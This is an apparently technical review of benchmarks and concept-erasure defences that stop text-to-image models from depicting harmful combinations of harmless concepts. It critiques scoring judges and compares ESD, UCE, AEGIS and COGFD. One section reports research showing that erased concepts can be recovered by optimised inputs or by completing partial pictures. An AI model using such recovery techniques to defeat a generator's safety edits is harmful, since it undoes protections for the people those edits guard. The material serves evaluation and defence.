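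During the screening, the researchers also fixed the random seed (the number that determines the starting noise) for each prompt. If the later test used the same seeds, FLUX.1 would have produced the same pictures again. Even with new seeds, the 98.43% figure mainly measures how reliably FLUX.1 repeats the result for which the prompt was selected. It does not estimate how often FLUX.1 would produce a harmful picture from an unscreened prompt about the same pair.

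*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined this problem in language-model test sets whose makers had used one model to pick out difficult examples. Scores were very sensitive to the choice of that model, and the set could be unfairly hard for other models built on the same base. The TwoHamsters screening is similar because it keeps the prompts on which FLUX.1 fails from a safety point of view. The 2021 experiments were about drawing conclusions from sentences, so they support the objection only by analogy.

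Screening is still useful because a prompt that no generator can draw cannot be used to measure safety, and testing a defence on FLUX.1 requires prompts that produce the harmful combination without the defence. The set is therefore better suited to comparing defences on one model than to ranking FLUX.1 against the other models.

The screening did not select prompts based on the other nine models' successes, although it probably helped those models somewhat because it favours scenes that are easy to draw. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and CogView4 produced the harmful picture for almost 97% of the prompts in the first version. Both use transformers, as FLUX.1 does, so the same prompts may be easy for all three. Stable Diffusion 1.4 provides more independent evidence because its design is so different. Its later CMDR of 14.67% means that even a model with little in common with FLUX.1 usually conveyed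 the harm once it had drawn both concepts. The general finding therefore holds despite the objection, but FLUX.1's near-perfect failure rate should not be taken at face value.

### The automatic judge

There were tens of thousands of pictures, too many to inspect by hand, so the researchers trained a classifier, MCCU-ViT, to do most of the evaluation. A CLIP-type encoder with fixed weights turns each picture into an embedding. One small network identifies the first concept from that embedding, another identifies the second, and a third assigns a safety category.

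The first version explains that the software gave priority to the two concept networks because they were right more than 98% of the time, whereas the network for the safety category was right only about 80% of the time. If the software recognised both concepts in a pair with high confidence, it looked up the harm that the researchers had assigned to that pair. This raised overall accuracy above 99%.

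Such a lookup treats the presence of both concepts as proof of harm, so it would label the harmless family dinner as harmful. The accuracy figure could not reflect that mistake, because in the first version's set the pictures with both parts of a pair came from prompts written to be harmful. The later version describes a method that combines the scores of all three networks. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a CMDR well above zero in that version, so the newer judge evidently classifies some pictures containing both concepts as harmless.

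Three experts rated 500 pictures from TwoHamsters from 1 (safe) to 5 (unsafe), and the correlation between their consensus and MCCU-ViT's scores was 0.83. The correlation fell to 0.49 when they rated 500 pictures from HarmfulCmb, an older set by Nie and colleagues with combinations that were new to MCCU-ViT. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit to MCCU-ViT's scores would account for 69% of the variation in human ratings on familiar combinations and 24% on new ones.

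Zhang and colleagues conclude that MCCU-ViT can replace human annotators in large evaluations and that it has learned patterns that transfer to new combinations. Using it in place of annotators is reasonable for the 51 pairs it was trained on, but the evidence for transfer is weak. The first version of the paper describes MCCU-ViT as an evaluator for this one benchmark, not a general filter.

Correlation also doesn't show whether the judge's threshold for harm matches people's. If it rated every picture one point too high, it would still correlate perfectly with people, but it might call many harmless pictures harmful. MDR depends on yes-or-no verdicts, so error rates would be more useful. The judge's recall on test pictures in the first version was 99.49%. If it missed harmful FLUX.1 pictures at the same rate, it would wrongly label about 30 of them harmless. That is more than half of the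 54 pictures that make up FLUX.1's CMDR of 0.93%, so this CMDR is hard to distinguish from zero.

The judge may also be less reliable on other generators. It was trained on the TwoHamsters pictures, which FLUX.1 probably generated during the screening, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 often produces distorted objects. If the judge missed a misshapen bottle that a person would recognise, Stable Diffusion 1.4 would appear safer than it is.

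### Pairs, averages and counts

The researchers limited the main test to pairs because pairs are easier for people to check and the harm is easier to trace to a particular interaction. They argue that longer combinations are harder to detect because the harmful meaning is spread over more ordinary details, but they support this with examples, not rates. Longer combinations could raise or lower MDR. A filter has less to recognise in a request with four concepts, but the generator also has more chances to leave something out.

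The 51 pairs have about 115 prompts each on average, for a total of 5,851. Prompts for the same pair share two concepts and usually the same reason for being harmful, so the test covers far less variety than one would expect from the total. The prompts are also unevenly distributed. In the first version, 23.9% were about illegal activity and only 1.0% about public health. An overall MDR therefore depends heavily on which pairs happened to have many prompts that passed the screening.

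Average MDR across the models tested varied widely between pairs. It was near zero for a burning Notre-Dame and among the highest for a burning school. Generators are unlikely to have learned to avoid depicting burning schools but not burning cathedrals. They may instead draw a famous landmark more recognisably than a school, which would be another case of poor drawing being mistaken for safety.

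Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. The later version gives a total of 20,073 prompts, but the parts it lists add up to 19,573. It also gives the number of pairs in its erasure tests as four in one place and ten in another. The 500-prompt difference does not affect the rates above if the figure of 5,851 is right, but anyone repeating the work should count the released data first.

### What other test sets measure

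HarmfulCmb is smaller, with ten themes and 100 combinations each. Nie and colleagues had ChatGPT write the combinations, ran them through Stable Diffusion, and kept those whose pictures showed the intended harm. Five themes are about minors, covering drinking, smoking, driving, weapons and labour. The others include drink-driving and smoking during pregnancy, which doesn't quite match the paper's statement that the set contains only content related to minors.

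HarmfulCmb has the same selection problem as TwoHamsters, this time with Stable Diffusion as the favoured model. Nie and colleagues used the set to test erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so starting with prompts that worked was sensible. But a ranking of different generators on HarmfulCmb would have the same weakness.

HarmfulCmb is better at testing whether a defence covers a whole theme. For each theme, the researchers gave the erasure method one combination and tested it on the other 99, generating five pictures for each, or 495 in total. People then judged whether each picture matched the theme, which avoids the errors of an automatic judge, but the paper reports no figure for how far they agreed. The benchmark also counts harmful pictures without separately recording whether both concepts appeared, so a model that can no longer draw wine would appear to prevent underage drinking. The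 researchers rely on other tests to find such damage.

Some prompts in HarmfulCmb are not combinations of harmless parts. Several of the published drink-driving samples explicitly describe the driver as drunk, so a text filter could catch them by their wording. This matters little for a study of erasure, but it makes HarmfulCmb a weak test of whether a prompt filter can detect harmful combinations.

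General safety prompt sets omit more of what is needed to test for harmful combinations. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) introduced I2P, a widely used collection of prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. Its makers searched an online gallery for keywords such as "violence", "theft" and "drug use", and sorted the results into seven categories. Such a search tends to find prompts close to an explicit harm. *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023) found that Midjourney's filter would have blocked 34% of the more than 4,700 prompts, and that the prompts most likely to produce inappropriate pictures more often contained banned words.

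I2P has the advantage of prompts written by real users, some of which may well describe compositional harm. But it does not label which concepts combine to cause the harm, and it has no matching prompts for each concept alone. If a model produces a harmless picture, I2P alone cannot show whether the model avoided the harm or just failed to draw part of the prompt. The newer *UniSAFE* (2026) does include harm from combinations, but these cases use two acceptable pictures and a neutral instruction to merge them, which is a different kind of request from a text prompt.

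## Erasing a single concept from a model

Concept erasure aims to prevent a harmful picture by changing the generator so that it can no longer draw some part of that picture. Researchers developed it to remove single unwanted concepts, mainly nudity and the styles of particular artists, and most methods still target one concept at a time. ESD and UCE, both from 2023, introduced the main approaches. They were built for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but newer studies still use them as baselines.

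### ESD: training a model away from a concept

Retraining a generator on filtered pictures takes a lot of computation and is only partly effective. Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 hours of processor time to train on filtered data, yet it still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts from the 4,703 prompts in I2P, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report these figures in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* and propose a method that takes less computation, called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It needs only the original model and the name of the unwanted concept.

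ESD aims to make a picture x less likely the more strongly it shows the concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

P_old(c | x) is the probability, according to the original model, that c describes the picture, and η sets the strength of the erasure. A picture that strongly suggests Van Gogh has a large denominator, so it becomes less likely relative to other pictures. These probabilities are impractical to compute directly, but Bayes' rule turns the formula into a target for the predicted noise (the step number is left out again):

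target noise = ε(z) − η · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Both predictions on the right-hand side come from a frozen copy of the original model. The bracketed term is how much the prompt changes the prediction, which classifier-free guidance adds and ESD subtracts. With η = 1, the target is 2ε(z) − ε(z, c), which is as far from the unprompted prediction as the prompted prediction is, but in the opposite direction.

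In each training step, the copy being trained first produces a partly denoised latent from the concept's name. The frozen copy then predicts the noise twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt, and the formula combines the two predictions into a target. The software then adjusts the weights of the copy being trained to move its prediction for the name closer to this target. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this step 1,000 times.

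Afterwards, ordinary guidance works against the concept. If the new model matches the target exactly and its unprompted prediction hasn't changed, guidance of strength w gives

ε(z) − (1 + w) · η · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

so stronger guidance moves the picture further away from the concept.

The effect also depends on which weights training changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, so it erases a concept mainly when the prompt names it. ESD-u changes the other layers of the U-Net, which help draw the concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. When the researchers erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x barely affected other painters' styles, while ESD-u also removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from their pictures. They preferred ESD-u for erasing nudity because many prompts lead to nudity without naming it.

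### UCE: calculating new weights

ESD has to train the model again for each new target. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate the new weights directly instead, in less than a minute. Their method, UCE, changes the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn a text embedding c into a key and a value. Each matrix W₀ receives a replacement W, chosen to minimise

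Σ(i in E) ‖W·cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ(j in P) ‖W·cⱼ − W₀·cⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the list E of concepts to erase and is small when each unwanted embedding cᵢ produces a new output vᵢ. For an artist's name, vᵢ can be the output that the original matrix gives for "art". To suppress nudity, the researchers use the output for an empty prompt. The second sum covers the list P of protected concepts and is small when their outputs stay the same.

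This problem has an exact solution:

W = [Σ(i in E) vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ(j in P) W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ] · [Σ(i in E) cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ(j in P) cⱼcⱼᵀ]⁻¹

In the first bracket, the sum over E links each unwanted embedding to its new output, and the sum over P links each protected embedding to its old output. The sums in the second bracket measure how strongly the embeddings in both lists point in each direction of the embedding space. Inverting the second bracket corrects for directions that several concepts share, which would otherwise count more than once.

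UCE handled fairly long lists of concepts to erase. One experiment used 1,000 artists, erasing some and protecting the rest. With 100 artists erased, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 31.32 to 30.08, and the FID rose from 14.49 to 15.09. With 500 erased, the model was badly damaged, with a CLIP score of 21.06 and an FID of 72.40. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline, because the calculation works on any generator with linear cross-attention projections.

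Because the projection is linear, it is easy to see what UCE does to prompts on neither list. Suppose W meets every condition exactly, and a new embedding x equals a·c₁ + b·c₂, where c₁ is erased and c₂ is protected. Then

W·x = a·v₁ + b·W₀·c₂

The edit affects x in proportion to a. UCE can therefore change harmless neighbours of the target that have a large a, while leaving unusual descriptions of the unwanted thing, which have a small a, almost unchanged.

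### Beyond one fixed word

Both methods require someone to choose a name for the target concept. *CRCE* (2025) points out that ESD removes its target without accounting for related concepts. The best wording also varies with the target. *Obliviate* (2026), a method for a different family of image generators, found that a short prompt worked best for erasing a brand logo, while a looser concept such as explicit content benefited from a longer description.

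Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this weakness the "word concept abyss" in *SAGE*. Training that repeatedly erases one fixed word leaves the model still responding to related descriptions. SAGE replaces the fixed word with a learned embedding, a list of numbers that need not match any real word. It searches for an embedding that still leads to the unwanted concept, trains the model away from it, and repeats. Training changes only the text encoder, and a frozen copy of the original denoiser provides the reference for what the concept looks like. To limit damage to unrelated concepts, SAGE also tries to preserve the relations between them and gives extra protection to those that have drifted most.

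Because all the changes are in the text encoder, a developer can move the edited encoder to another generator that uses the same one. This is convenient within the Stable Diffusion family but doesn't help with a generator that has a different encoder.

Pictures can describe a concept in more detail than a phrase. Co-Erasing, another method from 2025, uses pictures of the unwanted concept together with its name. *VisualErase* (2026) goes further and uses pairs of pictures. For nudity, it has 109 pairs in which only the clothing differs, while the person, pose and scene stay the same. This trains the model on what should replace the unwanted part as well as what to remove. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) also uses unsafe and safe pairs because, it argues, simply pushing a model away from a concept often spoils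 the structure of the picture.

A harder case is a prompt that describes something harmless but leads to a picture that looks like a banned one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, call such descriptions visual synonyms. In the text encoder's space, these descriptions are close to ordinary harmless prompts and far from explicit ones. *AEGIS* found that the model's internal state during generation resembled the state for a harmless prompt in the early steps, then moved towards the state for an explicit one. A defence that acts only on words may therefore miss these prompts.

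AEGIS acts during generation and leaves the weights alone. Attention layers consist of many parallel units, called heads, and each head adds its own contribution v to the picture. The researchers used a statistical model to find the heads that best separate unsafe pictures from harmless ones. For violence in Stable Diffusion 1.4, about 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the effect. A reference prompt that names the banned content gives each of these heads a direction a, and AEGIS pushes the head's contribution away from it:

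v_new = v − α · ω · ‖v‖ · a

The factor α sets the overall strength. The gate ω equals cos(v, a) / β, clipped to the range 0 to 1, so a contribution that doesn't resemble the banned content stays unchanged.

The table below gives the share of harmless descriptions that still produced a picture flagged as unsafe.

| | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no defence | 98% | 65% |
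| with ESD-u | 80% | 30% |
| with UCE | 30% | 15% |
| with AEGIS | 3% | 0% |
| FLUX.1, no defence | 85% | 58% |
| with AEGIS | 40% | 26% |

The comparison on Stable Diffusion gives AEGIS an advantage, because Huang and colleagues used harmless descriptions of this kind to choose its heads, while ESD and UCE received only their usual targets. When they also trained ESD on such descriptions, its rate fell to 0% for both nudity and violence. They emphasise the loss of quality, but for nudity the FID rose only from 69.41 to 70.45 and the CLIP score fell from 30.58 to 29.56. Another method, AdvUnlearn, reached 0% for nudity when trained on such descriptions and improved on both quality measures. The training prompts therefore seem to explain much of the difference. AEGIS may still be better at preserving harmless look-alikes such as chopped tomatoes, which the retrained methods sometimes distorted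 in the published examples.

The nudity figures also depend on NudeNet, an automatic detector. *VisualErase* reports that NudeNet often flags censored or non-explicit pictures, so the rates may be too high for every method. A bigger concern for anyone who wants to use AEGIS now is that it roughly halved the rate on FLUX.1, where four in ten of the nudity prompts still succeeded. Since AEGIS is a separate step during generation, someone with a copy of the model could presumably leave it out.

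### Is the concept gone?

The ESD paper claimed that nobody could circumvent the erasure, even with access to the weights. Researchers have since recovered erased concepts from many edited models by optimising the input.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) explains this by distinguishing two ways erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer guides the model to the concept, but the model can still draw it if something else guides it there. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. An ordinary test prompt cannot distinguish the two, because asking for an erased concept, such as a church, produces a picture without it in both cases.

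The researchers therefore tested edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in several other ways. They optimised inputs, asked the models to fill in a masked part of a picture, and gave them unfinished pictures from the original model to complete. They also added extra noise during generation so that the process could deviate further from its usual path. The tests covered ten objects, including a church and a golf ball, and three art styles.

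The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last row gives its accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better. Gradient ascent trains a model directly to become worse at drawing the concept. STEREO searches for inputs that revive the concept and also trains the model further.

| | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | Gradient ascent | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
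| Optimised embedding | 71.2% | 65.9% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| Completing a picture after 10 of 50 steps | 62.1% | 54.8% | 36.9% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Extra noise | 21.9% | 30.7% | 27.7% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 52.2% | 52.8% |

All five methods appear to work on an ordinary prompt, but the other tests show clear differences between them. Lu and colleagues class UCE and both forms of ESD as avoidance, and gradient ascent as closer to destruction. The methods that better resist recovery of the erased concept also leave the model much less reliable at generating unrelated concepts.

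The researchers also examined what replaced the concept as they strengthened the edit. With gradient ascent, the model tended to produce one nearby alternative. ESD produced more varied pictures, similar to those from an empty prompt. This is consistent with the ESD formula, which moves the prediction for the concept's name away from the concept without specifying a replacement.

A recovered picture doesn't prove that the model still contained everything needed to draw it. An embedding optimised to produce a church may itself carry information about churches, and a picture from the original model may already have a steeple after ten steps. The low scores of the model erased with gradient ascent suggest that this outside information is not enough by itself, but that model had also become worse at drawing in general, which might explain its scores. A useful control would be to run the same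 tests on a model that draws well but has never learned the concept.

The tests also give conflicting results for some methods. STEREO resisted the optimised embeddings well, yet it completed the unfinished pictures in 21.2% of cases. The researchers ran the extra-noise test several times and kept the picture that best matched the concept, so its figures are not ordinary success rates. For these reasons, avoidance and destruction are better understood as two ends of a scale than as two separate classes. Lu and colleagues leave actions, relations and abstract ideas such as violence for other studies, so their results don't directly show how well erasure would work on the act of drinking.

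### Subclasses, variants and leaking attributes

Producing an optimised input takes some technical skill, but Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) found in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that ordinary descriptions often have the same effect. They built a test set called SEE from 79 everyday objects in 11 categories. Each object appears alone and with every combination of a size, a colour and a material, which makes 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. They applied six erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, and generated four pictures for each prompt.

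The first test checked whether erasing an object also erased its variants. A model that has lost the concept of a car should not draw a red car or a small metallic car either. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the requested object for about 93% of such prompts. After erasure, the figure was 33% with ESD, 30% with UCE and 23% with RECE, the best method. The methods worked well on the object's bare name and close variants, but less well on descriptions further from that name.

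Erasing a whole category was much less effective. After "vehicle" was erased with either UCE or ESD, prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. In seven of the 11 categories, all six methods left the rate above 80%. The lowest rates, between 57% and 67%, were for kitchen and indoor objects. The check is somewhat lenient, because CLIP had to assign each picture to one of the 11 categories, so a badly drawn car could still count as a vehicle. But the rates are too close to those of the original model for this to explain the failure.

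The methods also made the models worse at drawing objects that should have been unaffected. Accuracy on these objects fell from about 92% to 67% with UCE and 54% with ESD, and the loss was greatest for objects similar to the target. In one example, all the edited models shown could no longer draw a blue chair after the researchers erased "blue couch". The linear calculation for UCE predicts both kinds of failure, but it doesn't apply to ESD, which has no such formula for its weights.

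The last test measured how often an attribute moves to the wrong object. Each prompt named two objects and gave an attribute to the one targeted for erasure, as in a blue couch beside a potted plant. The other object wrongly took on the attribute in 35% of cases with the original model, and in 52% to 61% after erasure. With the couch erased, for example, the model can paint the plant blue instead. Saha and colleagues saw a similar shift in some attention maps, where the weight for "wooden" moved from an erased bench to a bird.

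Erasing all 63 variants of an object one after another was a partial remedy, and suppressed the object better than erasing them all at once. This is possible when the variants come from a fixed template of sizes, colours and materials, but it would be far more difficult for a theme such as underage drinking, which has no such template.

### The cost to composition

Leaking attributes are one sign that erasure disrupts how a model combines concepts. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage across 17 methods of removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It tested the resulting models on prompts for harmless scenes from two benchmarks, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, which cover colours, shapes, positions, numbers and combinations of objects.

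The table shows six of the methods. The second column is the share of 200 nudity-related prompts on which erasure succeeded. The third is the change in the average T2I-CompBench++ score, and the last is the success rate on GenEval prompts with two objects.

| | Nudity removed | Change in composition | Two objects drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | – | 35.1% |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | 26.8% |
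| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | 24.0% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | 32.3% |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | not reported |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | 0.3% |

After erasure, the models mostly kept their ability to draw single objects. ESD still drew them correctly 90.3% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original model, but its success with two objects fell by almost a third. On T2I-CompBench++, scores for object position fell most, by an average of 41.4% across the methods. Percentage drops for position can be misleading, though, because the original model was already poor at it. On GenEval, the original model placed objects correctly in only 3.3% of cases, and UCE's 38.5% drop brought that to 2.0%.

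How a method erases a concept seems to affect composition at least as much as how thoroughly it erases it. Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between strong erasure and good composition, but their figures support a weaker claim. Across all 17 methods, the rank correlation between the strength of the erasure and the loss in composition is only about 0.33. Six methods removed nudity in all 200 cases, and their losses in composition range from 2.8% to 83.7%. Some of the most aggressive methods do severely damage the model, but MACE and RACE removed less nudity than ACE and still lost far more composition.

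ACE also has side effects. On nudity prompts that the researchers rewrote to ask for the same scenes without nudity, its prompt-following score fell by 14.7%, compared with 11.4% for ResAlign-u and only 1.8% for UCE. General benchmarks can miss this damage because it is concentrated near the erased concept, where Saha and colleagues also found the most damage.

Results for one method can also differ greatly between studies. Komaei Koma and colleagues found an FID of 18.24 with UCE, close to the original model's 17.87. The AEGIS study found 110.35 with UCE, compared with 68.58 for the original. The two teams used different numbers of pictures, which changes FID values, but the original model's higher FID in the AEGIS study already reflects that. Huang and colleagues report the same quality figures for UCE in their nudity and violence tests, so they may have used a single model with several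 concepts erased. A developer would have to measure the damage on the model they intend to release.

Erasing a concept can also make a model look safer than it is by weakening its ability to combine objects, just as poor drawing made Stable Diffusion 1.4 look safer. A model that draws two objects together less often after erasure will produce fewer pictures of a child with wine, even if the erased concept has nothing to do with alcohol.

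### When every part is worth keeping

Erasing a single concept makes sense when the generator should never draw it, but in compositional harm each concept is acceptable on its own. To prevent pictures of underage drinking, a developer could erase "wine", but the model could then no longer draw wine at a dinner party or in a still life, and a prompt with beer might still produce the harmful image. Erasing "alcoholic drink" would cover both in principle, but the results for "vehicle" suggest that the model would still draw the individual drinks. Erasing "child" would make the generator useless for family pictures.

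Erasing the action would be no better, because drinking is as legitimate as wine. A model that could not show anyone drinking could not show a child drinking juice. Newer methods do attempt to erase concepts of this kind, and *EraseAnything++* (2026), which works on FLUX-type generators, includes ten relationships among its test concepts.

A developer could instead erase "a child drinking wine" as a single concept, but this can also push the model away from ordinary children and ordinary glasses, much as erasing a blue couch damaged the blue chair. The bracket in the ESD formula contains the whole difference that the phrase makes to the predicted noise, including the child and the glass, and nothing in the formula separates these from the harmful relation.

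UCE can at least put "child" and "wine" on its protected list, but this limits what the edit can change. Suppose the embedding of the whole phrase is a·child + b·wine + r, where r is what the phrase adds beyond its two parts. If the outputs for "child" and "wine" must stay the same, the edit can change only the output for r. When r is small, the matrix has to change a great deal in that direction to hide the scene, and the output for any harmless phrase with a similar r will change too. The family dinner, with the same child and the same wine, would probably be affected. Combination erasure methods such as COGFD try to overcome this problem by removing the pairing while explicitly protecting its parts.

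## Erasing a combination while keeping its parts

COGFD, Nie and colleagues' method for erasing combinations, first uses language models to expand one named combination into a list of others with the same theme. It then fine-tunes the generator to produce pictures of those combinations that differ from its old ones, while keeping its pictures of the individual concepts close to what they were.

### Building the graph

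COGFD starts with one combination and its theme, for example "kids drink wine" and "underage drinking". Two agents that run on the language model GPT-4 build a graph around it. The Generator writes the entries, and the Reviewer looks for mistakes and asks for corrections until it finds no more. The graph has three kinds of link:

- Conjunction (∧) connects a combination with its parts, here "kid", "drink" and "wine".
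- Equivalence (≡) connects phrases with the same meaning, such as "kids drink wine" and "children consume wine".
- Inclusion (⊑) connects a phrase with more specific ones, such as "wine" with "red wine".

The software then picks one of the new combinations at random, has the agents build a smaller graph around it, and merges that graph into the main one. The researchers used two of these rounds for the harmful themes.

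In the published example, the Generator listed "youth drinks beverage" under "kids drink wine". Fine-tuning on that entry would have taught the model not to draw a young person with a glass of juice. The Reviewer changed it to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages" but left some smaller errors, such as listing "alcoholic beverage" as a kind of wine. That error does no damage when the target is underage drinking, but each broader term brings the list closer to harmless scenes.

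The list is also short. The example contains six combinations, but its seven terms for the child, six for drinking and seven for the wine could form 7 × 6 × 7 = 294. COGFD therefore depends on the model generalising from a few phrases to many others that were not in its training.

### The loss function

Diffusion models form the main shapes of a picture in the early denoising steps and add details later. Nie and colleagues reason that a combination appears when the main shapes of all its parts form in the same picture, so they fine-tune the model only on the early steps. They change only the cross-attention layers.

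Let D(p) be the distance between the model being trained and a frozen copy of the original on a prompt p. The software gives both models the same noisy latent, measures the difference between their noise predictions, and adds up these differences over the early steps. For a combination m with parts c₁ to cₖ, training minimises

L = α · exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) · exp(D(c₁) + … + D(cₖ))

The first term shrinks as the model's behaviour on the combination changes, while the second grows as its behaviour on the parts changes. The parameter α sets the balance between the two terms. The table shows the results for α = 0.5 and for α = 0.1, the value Nie and colleagues used.

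| State of the model | D on the combination | Total D on the parts | Loss, α = 0.5 | Loss, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Moved mainly on the combination | 2 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Moved equally on both | 2 | 2 | 3.76 | 6.66 |

With equal weights, the model gains by moving on the combination alone and pays heavily for moving on both. The published weight is much stricter, because a movement of 0.1 on the parts already cancels the whole gain from the combination. The first term cannot fall below zero, so the loss can stay under 1 only while

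(1 − α) · exp(total D on the parts) < 1

This allows the parts to move by up to 0.69 when α is 0.5, but only by up to 0.105 when α is 0.1. As published, COGFD gives much higher priority to preserving the parts than to removing the combination.

The loss does not specify what should replace the erased combination. A large D(m) shows only that the model's predictions have changed, and the new image might still show a child with wine. The loss also protects the parts only as separate prompts. It protects "kid" and "wine", but not a family dinner that contains both, and the prompt for that dinner may share most of its words with the prompts that the model is trained away from.

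### The original tests

Nie and colleagues tested COGFD mainly on harmless combinations of an object and a painting style from the UnlearnCanvas test set. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared CLIP scores for the target combinations, which should fall, with scores for single concepts, which should not. They also removed each kind of link from the graph in turn and tried training on different denoising steps, which run from 1,000 (pure noise) down to 0 (the finished latent).

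| Version | CLIP score, combinations | CLIP score, single concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.13 | 31.40 |
| Full COGFD (steps 750–1,000) | 22.38 | 29.75 |
| Without conjunction | 20.77 | 25.02 |
| Without equivalence | 27.72 | 28.10 |
| Without inclusion | 24.61 | 27.91 |
| Steps 990–1,000 only | 23.09 | 30.05 |
| Steps 500–750 only | 29.57 | 29.90 |
| Steps 0–250 only | 30.97 | 30.24 |

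Full COGFD lowers the score for combinations by 10.75 points and the score for single concepts by only 1.65. Without conjunction, the software cannot split a combination into parts to protect, and the score for single concepts falls by 6.38 points. Without equivalence, the list of combinations is shorter and the erasure is only half as strong.

The results for denoising steps support the idea that the combination forms early. Training on the noisiest hundredth of the steps worked about as well as training on the noisiest quarter; the difference of 0.71 is well within the reported margins of nearly two points. Training on the last quarter had little effect on the combinations and still lowered the scores for single concepts by more than a point.

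A fall in CLIP score doesn't show whether the picture lacks the object, the style or both, so a second experiment, which used a classifier, is more informative. The researchers erased 100 combinations of ten objects and ten styles. They trained each method until the classifier recognised neither the object nor the style in pictures of the target combination, then tested other combinations.

| | COGFD | UCE | ESD | Original model |
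|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognised, when the prompt shares the erased object | 93.7% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 98.8% |
| Style recognised, when the prompt shares the erased style | 92.2% | 73.1% | 41.1% | 98.8% |

This is good evidence that COGFD preserves the parts, because every method first had to reach the same degree of erasure. However, the stopping rule requires more than separating the two concepts. A request for a cat in a sketch style now produces neither a recognisable cat nor a recognisable sketch, although losing one of them would have been enough. A user who asks for a child with wine would probably be better served by an image of a child with something else.

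The paper also reports the correlation between the scores for combinations and for single concepts during training. It was 81.8% for COGFD and between 88.5% and 99.2% for four other methods, and Nie and colleagues take COGFD's lower figure as a sign of successful separation. Correlation is a poor measure of separation because it shows whether two scores fall at the same time but not how far each falls. A method that barely lowered the scores for single concepts could still have a correlation near 100%.

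Only one of the main tests, the human count on HarmfulCmb, uses harmful themes. It uses one combination per theme for tuning and 99 for testing. COGFD had a lower count on every theme than all five methods designed for single concepts. The paper shows the counts only as bars and includes no bar for the unedited model, so readers can't tell from the chart how much of the original problem COGFD removed.

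The comparison also favours COGFD because its fine-tuning used a whole graph of related combinations, while the other methods received only the starting one. UCE accepts a list of concepts to erase and another to protect, so the researchers could have given it the same graph. Without that control, COGFD's advantage might come mostly from the graph, which GPT-4 wrote. The graph may also match the test unusually well, because a related model, ChatGPT, wrote the HarmfulCmb phrases. Real users may describe the same scene in ways that neither model would suggest.

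### A harder test on a larger model

TwoHamsters later tested COGFD and eight other defences on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger model than the one COGFD was built for. The tests used only the ten concept pairs with the most prompts, to save computing time. Two of the defences only change the text that guides the model, by adding a standing instruction or a negative prompt.

| | Defended (MDR) | Harmful pair drawn (UAR) | Safe pair drawn (SAR) | Single concept drawn (SCR) | Unrelated concepts drawn (NCR) |
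|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, unedited | 22.75% | 81.28% | 89.80% | 95.93% | 88.52% |
| Standing instruction | 26.60% | 78.61% | 91.60% | 96.49% | 78.22% |
| Negative prompt | 34.12% | 71.44% | 83.60% | 94.47% | 71.75% |
| ESD | 39.87% | 66.85% | 88.60% | 93.31% | 71.85% |
| UCE | 38.60% | 65.67% | 89.06% | 93.07% | 70.17% |
| RECE | 32.36% | 71.53% | 80.58% | 86.48% | 66.97% |
| SPEED | 37.57% | 69.51% | 89.14% | 93.16% | 73.78% |
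| PromptSlider | 24.38% | 79.70% | 89.20% | 95.85% | 74.08% |
| KSCU | 44.62% | 61.00% | 88.24% | 91.32% | 71.41% |
| COGFD | 37.57% | 69.64% | 89.62% | 95.44% | 74.48% |

COGFD raised the defence rate by about 15 points, but more than six in ten prompts still produced the harmful picture. Three methods for single concepts, KSCU, ESD and UCE, had higher defence rates, and a fourth, SPEED, had the same rate. COGFD preserved single concepts better, losing only half a point on them, while those four methods lost between 2.6 and 4.6 points.

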